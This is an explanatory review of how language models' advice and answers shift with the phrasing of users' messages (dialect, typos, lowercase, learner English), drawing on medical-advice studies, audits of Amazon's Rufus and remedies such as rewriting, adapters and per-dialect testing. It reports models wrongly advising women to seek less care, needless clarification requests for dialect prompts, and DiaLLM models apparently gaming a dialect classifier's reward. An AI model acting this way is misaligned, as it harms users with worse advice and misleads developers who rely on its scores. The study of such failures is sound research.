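Health services are starting to use language models to help answer patients. Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested how models' treatment advice changes when a patient's message looks or sounds different but describes the same symptoms. They used just over 200 messages, some from a forum where people ask doctors for advice and some attached to summaries of cancer patients that GPT-4 had written. They tested GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and a medical model called Palmyra-Med.

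The researchers made nine changes. A small Llama model swapped or removed the patient's gender, or made the language uncertain or "colorful" (more dramatic). Simple text rules added exclamation marks, typos or extra spaces, or put everything in lower or upper case. The same Llama model, which was also one of the four being tested, recorded whether the replies told the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get another medical resource, such as a test.

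The table shows the results for managing at home, averaged over the four models. All figures are percentage points above what the researchers found by rerunning the unchanged messages, so they exclude ordinary random variation. Wrong reductions are cases where doctors' answers called for more care. (The columns don't cover the same set of cases, so they can't be subtracted from one another.)

| Change to the message | Advice changed | Less care advised | Less care advised wrongly |
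|---|---|---|---|
| Colorful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| All upper case | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Advice on whether to see a clinician changed less, by 0.9 to 5.4 points. Typing errors often changed the advice about managing at home but did not significantly shift it toward less care. Removing capital letters, which many people never type on a phone, wrongly reduced the recommended care more often than typing errors did.

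Gourabathina and colleagues report that overall accuracy on these messages did not change. The models evidently made fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as recommending care that a patient didn't need. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss the shift toward more dangerous mistakes.

After most of the changes, the models' advice on seeing a clinician changed more often for women than for men, and the models more often wrongly told women not to go. With extra spaces, the models made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but the models more often wrongly told women to stay home. When the researchers removed all mention of gender, similar gaps appeared between patients the models guessed to be women and those they guessed to be men. A model's inferences about the writer may therefore affect its advice, as with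 the inferred identities discussed earlier.

The study's results are harder to interpret for non-native speakers. The researchers use typing errors and extra spaces to represent people with limited English, among others. But learners' messages differ from native speakers' mainly in grammar and vocabulary, and the researchers changed neither in the way a learner would. The results apply better to people who type carelessly or on a device that corrupts the text.

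A model may be right to change its advice when a patient uses uncertain or colorful language. "I think I might have a fever" is weaker evidence than "I have a fever", and a dramatic description could suggest either a serious illness or an anxious patient. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) therefore compares models' treatment decisions on altered cases with clinicians' decisions. Capitalization and spacing carry no such information, so changes in advice caused by them are easier to call mistakes.

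A second experiment asked models to diagnose about 1,300 cases, mostly from medical exam questions. All seven changes tested lowered accuracy, by 5 to 9 points. When the model read the full case, accuracy fell 7.0 points with typing errors and 7.7 with lowercase text. These very different changes had surprisingly similar effects, possibly because models had memorized some of the exam questions or because the researchers ran the altered and original cases in slightly different ways.

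In some versions of this experiment, another model played the patient in a conversation with the tested model. It worked from the altered case but may have written clean English, so the tested model may not have seen the typing errors. The loss was about the same in these conversations, which makes it less likely that the phrasing itself caused it.

### Reporting by developers

Outsiders can run audits, but only a developer can see every step of its product and test each one on thousands of messages. Amazon's description of Rufus includes the number of users, how fast it has grown and how likely users are to buy something, but not how accurate the answers are for speakers of any dialect or people with limited English. The engineers' post about the query planner reports its speed and cost but omits how often it misclassifies a message.

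Sales figures can't fill this gap. Amazon says that customers who use Rufus while shopping are over 60 percent more likely to buy something. But people who ask detailed questions about a jacket may already be closer to buying one, and shoppers who get useless replies may stop using the assistant and drop out of the comparison.

The number of people affected could still be large. In *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, Constantin (2026) reports Amazon's claim that more than 400 million people used the assistant in a year. If it regularly misread the phrasing of 1 percent of them, more than 4 million people would be affected.

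Harvey and colleagues suggest that companies with internal quality thresholds should apply the same threshold to each dialect. They acknowledge that a company doesn't have to respond to a published outside audit. An outside auditor also can't tell which step failed, so even a company that wants to fix the problem has to repeat much of the work.

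## Making systems less sensitive to phrasing

Developers can rewrite a prompt before the model reads it, ask the user what they meant, or train the model on more varied English. Training produced the largest measured gain, but that experiment used image generators, and the evidence for chatbots is much weaker. In the same experiment, rewriting the prompts recovered about a third of the lost performance and sometimes changed the prompts' meaning. Step-by-step reasoning often raises scores, but it doesn't reliably narrow the gap between scores on dialect and standard English.

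### Rewriting the prompt

The simplest remedy is to have a language model translate every message into standard English before passing it to the answering model. A developer can do this without access to the answering model's parameters. "This here jacket machine washable?" becomes "Is this jacket machine washable?" In the audit of Rufus, most incorrect replies to product questions came when "is" was missing, so restoring the verb would probably have prevented many of them. The translation would have to be fast, though, because it delays every answer.

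Rewriting can also erase a distinction that the dialect makes. Suppose two parents write to a health service in African American English:

| Message | Meaning | Careless rewrite | Better rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| My son wheezing | He is wheezing now | My son is wheezing | My son is wheezing right now |
| My son be wheezing | He wheezes regularly | My son is wheezing | My son often wheezes |

The first child may need help immediately, while the second may need an appointment and a test for asthma. The careless rewrite makes the two messages identical, so no later step can recover the difference. A rule that always turned "be" into "often" would fail too. In ReDial, a set of reasoning problems that dialect speakers rewrote, "how much money John be missin'" refers to a single shortfall, while "half as much as he be runnin'" probably refers to a usual amount. The rewriter has to work out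 the meaning from context, and a safer system would also give the answering model the original message.

Lin and colleagues had models restate ReDial's problems in standard English before solving them, but this did not close the gap between dialect and standard English scores. Scores on the standard versions generally rose too, even though they had no dialect to remove, so some of the gain on the dialect versions may come from the extra work on the problem rather than from the translation.

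Zhou, An and colleagues (2025), in *DialectGen*, tested how rewriting dialect prompts affects the output of image generators. They wrote pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "brand new sneakers" and "brand new kicks", and used a separate model to score how well each image matched the standard prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.5 averaged 77.9 out of 100 on the standard prompts and 57.8 on the dialect ones. Using GPT-5 to translate the dialect prompts into standard English before generating the images raised their average to 64.6. The gain ranged from 2.2 points for African American English to 10.4 for Singapore English.

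Their examples of failed rewrites show why the gain was small:

| Prompt | Meaning of the dialect word | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| a photo of the matha | Monastery (Indian English) | a photo of the math |
| a woman getting help from the dai | Midwife (Indian English) | a woman receiving help from the dai |
| a guy feeling blur at the front of the class | Confused (Singapore English) | a blurry guy at the front of the class |
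| two kids opening ang pow | Red packets (Singapore English) | two happy children opening traditional red envelopes for Chinese New Year |

The rewriting model treated "matha" as a typing error. It improved the grammar around "dai" but left "dai" itself, the one word that needed translating, unchanged. In the last example, the added festival caused the image generator to draw crowds, fireworks and lion dances.

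A system that can't reliably detect dialect has to rewrite every prompt, including those already in standard English. GPT-5's translation lowered the score on ordinary standard English captions by 1.2 points. If a share w of prompts is in dialect and rewriting raises their score by 6.8 points, the average score rises only when 6.8w > 1.2(1 − w), or when w exceeds 15 percent. Below that, a company that looks only at its average score would reject the rewriter even though it helps dialect speakers. The break-even share for a chatbot could be very different, since chatbots already understand many words that an image generator doesn't.

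For some requests, any rewriting is a mistake. If someone asks for proofreading and the rewriter corrects their text first, the model has nothing left to correct.

### Asking the user

Rewriting can't restore a fact that the message never contained. For "Yesterday called the bank. What I should do?", a system can ask, "Did the bank call you, or did you call the bank?" A question is worth asking when

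(1 − p) · L > c

where p is the probability of the likeliest reading, L is the harm of answering the wrong one, and c is the cost to the user of another exchange. Suppose a wrong answer is ten times as costly as a question. The system should then ask whenever p is below 90 percent. In the earlier example with invented numbers, each reading had a probability of 50 percent for a Spanish-speaking learner, so the system should ask. A model that had learned only from standard writers would put the likelier reading at 97 percent and answer without asking. To notice the ambiguity, it has to know how learners write.

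Clarifying questions mostly burden the people who already have difficulty. If an assistant questions 5 percent of fluent messages and 20 percent of learners' messages, a fluent writer who sends 50 messages a month answers two or three extra questions, while a learner who sends as many answers ten. Zhou and colleagues, who built the FABLE dataset of translated requests, call this extra interaction an equity cost. The user also has to understand the question and answer it in English, so a short question with two options is better than "Could you provide more context?"

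Assistants sometimes ask for clarification they don't need. Rufus asked for clarification or said it lacked information more often when prompts were in Indian or Singapore English, although those prompts made the same requests as the standard ones. Developers should therefore record how often the assistant asks for clarification of complete messages, separately from how often it does so when something is missing. The rate for complete messages should be low and the same for every group.

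None of the studies described so far tested clarifying questions as a remedy, but the Oxford medical trial suggests they could help, because participants often left out important symptoms at the start and some never mentioned them.

### Training on varied phrasing

Data augmentation means adding reworded prompts to the training data. A developer takes a prompt x with answer y, produces a variant x′ in dialect or learner English, and trains the model to answer y to both. If the rewording changes the question, this teaches the model a wrong answer.

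Consistency training compares the model's outputs directly. For each matched pair, it adds a penalty when the two output distributions diverge:

loss = −log p(y | x) + λ · ½ [KL(p(· | x) ‖ p(· | x′)) + KL(p(· | x′) ‖ p(· | x))]

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y) / q(y))

The first term rewards the right answer to the standard prompt, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 90 percent for the standard jacket question and 60 percent for the dialect version. The two KL terms are 0.23 and 0.31, which average 0.27, so the penalty is 0.27λ. The penalty is zero when the two distributions match. Computing it doesn't require a correct answer, so a developer can also apply it to matched prompts that have no answer key.

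The method fails when the paired prompts differ in meaning. For example, a program might pair "My son wheezing" with "My son be wheezing", when the training data correctly advises getting help now for the first and making an appointment for the second. With a very large λ, the model must give both messages the same distribution of answers. If q is the probability of the first piece of advice, training maximizes log q + log(1 − q), which is highest at q = ½. The model then gives each parent the wrong advice half the time, even though it could have answered both correctly.

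Pairing a clear message with an ambiguous one causes subtler damage. If "Yesterday I called the bank" is paired with "Yesterday called the bank", the model learns to assume that the writer of the second message made the call, and stops asking who did. Trans-EnV's checker accepted some rewrites that had changed the meaning, so people would need to check machine-made pairs before training on them.

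Zhou, An and colleagues observed a related failure. They trained the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the part that turns a prompt into a vector, with the loss

1 − cos(π(dialect prompt), π₀(standard prompt))

where π is the encoder in training and π₀ is a frozen copy of the original. This pulls the vector for "kicks" toward the original vector for "sneakers". The table compares it with rewriting.

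| Method | Dialect prompts | Ordinary standard prompts | Standard prompts with double-meaning words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 75.5 | 72.8 |
| GPT-5 translation | 64.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 |
| Matching loss alone | 78.0 | 67.1 | 46.3 |
| Matching loss with safeguards | 77.7 | 74.8 | 71.2 |

The last column shows the danger of learning only a word's dialect meaning. "Whip" can mean a car in African American English, and a model whose encoder has learned only that meaning will also draw a car when a speaker of standard English asks for a whip. The researchers added two safeguards. One keeps the vectors for standard prompts containing ambiguous words at their original values, and the other does something similar for ordinary captions by comparing them with a set of reference images. The final dialect score almost matched the original score of 77.9 for standard prompts.

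This gain is much larger than the one from rewriting, and the results were similar for a larger image generator and a video generator. But each pair differed in only one word, and image generators of this type are largely insensitive to grammar. So we can't tell from this experiment whether such training would help a chatbot with a missing "is", or with a dialect word absent from the training pairs.

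*DiaLLM* tested training chatbots on real dialect text. The researchers continued training three small models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing in 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. The table shows scores on the language-understanding benchmark GLUE and on a version of it in African American English.

| Model | Standard, before → after | Dialect, before → after | Gap, before → after |
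|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap between standard and dialect scores narrowed in all three models, but only Qwen became much better at dialect. Llama's gap narrowed mainly because its score on the standard variety fell, and Gemma became worse at both. A developer who tracked only the gap would count all three as successes.

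It's also unclear how much the dialect text contributed. After training on that text alone, all three models scored lower on the dialect benchmark than before, and Qwen's gain appeared only after fine-tuning on ordinary instructions. A fair test would compare Qwen with a copy that had the same fine-tuning but not the dialect text.

### Dialect adapters

Retraining a whole model is expensive and, as with Gemma, can damage what it already does well. An adapter is a small set of new parameters that a developer adds to a finished model. Training changes only these, and the original parameters stay frozen. In a widely used form called LoRA, the adapter is a product of two thin matrices added to one of the model's weight matrices:

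W = W₀ + BA

If the frozen matrix W₀ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 percent as many.

In 2023, three related projects applied adapters to English dialects. All of them left the underlying language model frozen.

| Method | What the researchers trained | Intended advantage |
|---|---|---|
| TADA | An adapter that makes the model's internal vectors for dialect text resemble those for standard text | Works with separate adapters for different tasks |
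| DADA | An adapter for each grammatical feature, and a component that combines them | Handles a dialect as a mixture of features |
| HyperLoRA | A second network that generates a LoRA adapter from linguists' description of a dialect | Covers dialects that were not in the training data |

Dialect adapters improved results on language-understanding tasks in dialect, using models much smaller than current chatbots. Most of the dialect text was generated by grammatical rules like those in Multi-VALUE, so the adapters may partly have learned to reverse those rules. Text with speakers' own vocabulary and spelling would be a harder test.

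Later researchers have used adapters on newer types of model, but for narrow purposes. *DiaLLM* describes LoRDD, a 2025 dialect adapter for the type of model behind chatbots, as limited to a specific task. It also says a 2026 project by Maheshwari and colleagues addressed classification. Neither project shows that an adapter would help a current general-purpose assistant give dialect speakers better answers.

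A system with one adapter per dialect also has to pick the right one. This is a real obstacle, since Oh and colleagues found that even Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had trouble identifying dialects of English. A model can still answer the jacket question without knowing where the shopper comes from, so Oh and colleagues go too far when they argue that a model that can't tell Canadian from Nigerian English can't reliably understand the request.

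### Step-by-step reasoning and larger models

Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning ability makes models more robust to unfamiliar phrasing. Comparing two of the models in their results tests this fairly directly, because DeepSeek-R1-70B is Llama-3.3-70B with extra training on a reasoning model's output. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost, on average, across 18 dialects produced by machine rewriting.

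| Benchmark | Llama-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-R1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2.0 | −0.5 (a gain) |
| ARC | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| TruthfulQA | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| GSM8K | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| WinoGrande | 10.7 | 12.4 |

The reasoning version lost less than Llama on four benchmarks and more on two. Across all six, it lost an average of 2.7 points, compared with 3.1 for Llama. Reasoning may help a little, but the difference is too small and uneven to support a general claim. Damage to the WinoGrande questions also affects both columns.

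Telling models to think step by step had inconsistent effects on problems written by dialect speakers. In tests by Lin and colleagues, it reduced GPT-4o's overall loss from 11.6 to 4.3 points but increased GPT-4's from 6.7 to 11.5. The loss shrank for five of the 12 models they tested both ways and grew for the other seven. Yang tested newer models, such as GPT-5.5, with and without step-by-step reasoning and found that a gap remained in every model family and size.

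Using a larger model is no more reliable a fix than reasoning. Llama-3-70B's score fell 6.6 points in dialect when it answered directly, while Llama-3-8B's fell only 0.9. The smaller model had fewer correct answers to lose, since it solved fewer than half of the problems in either version. A dialect speaker would still be better off with the larger one, so there is still a good argument for using stronger models. But neither size nor reasoning will help if a step before the model, such as a query planner, misinterprets the message.

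### Testing by language variety

Developers need to know whether their chosen remedy worked for each group. A release test could require a minimum number of prompts written by speakers of each variety and a minimum score for every variety. In the Arabic arithmetic results, GPT-5.4 averaged 88.9 percent across five dialects but scored 84.4 percent in Moroccan, so it would pass a test that required an average of 88 percent but fail one that required 85 percent in every dialect.

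That failure could be chance, because the Moroccan score is based on 250 problems and has a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 1,300 problems for each dialect. ReDial has roughly as many problems as a developer would need for one variety.

The writers also have to represent the users. Of the 11 ReDial writers who gave personal details, nine were men, all were between 23 and 35, and all had a degree. Lin and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that writers wouldn't use AI tools, a precaution others could adopt. But they also pre-filled the text box with the standard version, which may have kept the rewrites closer to the original than speakers' own prompts would be.

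Speakers of the dialect should be able to reject prompts that a program generates. *DialectGen* kept a pair of prompts only if two dialect speakers agreed that both prompts had the same meaning and that the dialect prompt was unambiguous. This removed 35.9 percent of the generated prompts. A performance floor set on unchecked prompts would partly reflect how well the rewriting program works.

After release, developers can rerun the same matched prompts through the product whenever a component changes. They can also monitor features of messages without classifying the people who write them. For example, they can detect Rufus's trouble with questions that omit "is" by comparing versions with and without the verb, and they don't need to know any shopper's race or nationality to do so.

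Inferring a user's dialect carries more risk. Someone who writes in African American English hasn't chosen to tell a shop their race, and a stored guess about it could leak or be used in credit or housing decisions. Even careful editing may not hide a writer's background. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a fine-tuned language model predicted writers' first languages from academic abstracts. Among abstracts written since chatbots became common, it correctly classified 86 percent of those by Chinese speakers.

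More than half of the recent abstracts that the same classifier labeled as American English belonged to another group. Such mistakes are a bigger problem when the group being detected is rare. Yang's probes could tell African American English from standard English with about 99 percent accuracy. If only 2 percent of a product's messages were in the dialect, a detector that was right 99 percent of the time on both varieties would correctly flag 1.98 percent of all messages and wrongly flag another 0.98 percent, so about a third of its flags would be mistakes. Passing the label to the answering model could trigger the condescension and refusals that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found when a biography described the user.

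### Adapting to the user or treating everyone alike

Some reasons for adapting are practical. "Kindly prepone the delivery" is a clear request in Indian English to bring a delivery forward, and a system adapted to that variety is less likely to misread it. Other reasons concern respect. *DiaLLM* argues that speakers should have the option of a reply in their own variety, whether or not they all want one, and that a model that can interpret every variety but writes in only one solves only half of the problem.

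One argument for treating everyone alike is that adapting to a user's phrasing can make replies worse. In the FABLE experiments, requests with weak organization and vocabulary tended to get replies with the same weaknesses, which few users would want. Imitated dialect can also sound like mockery, and developers don't yet know how to train models to write it well. *DiaLLM* rewarded models partly for the number of dialect features that a classifier detected in their replies. The training method that optimized this reward most strongly produced the fewest recognizable dialect markers in all three model families, so the models had apparently learned to score well on the classifier without writing convincing dialect.

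The two positions conflict less if a system decides interpretation, content and style separately. It should use everything in a message, including its dialect, to work out what the writer wants. It should then give everyone who wants the same thing the same facts and level of detail, and make the same decision about whether to refuse. Style can follow the user's stated preference, such as a saved setting for simpler English or a request for a reply in dialect. That way the system doesn't have to guess who the user is, and someone who writes in dialect but wants a cover letter in formal English can ask for one.
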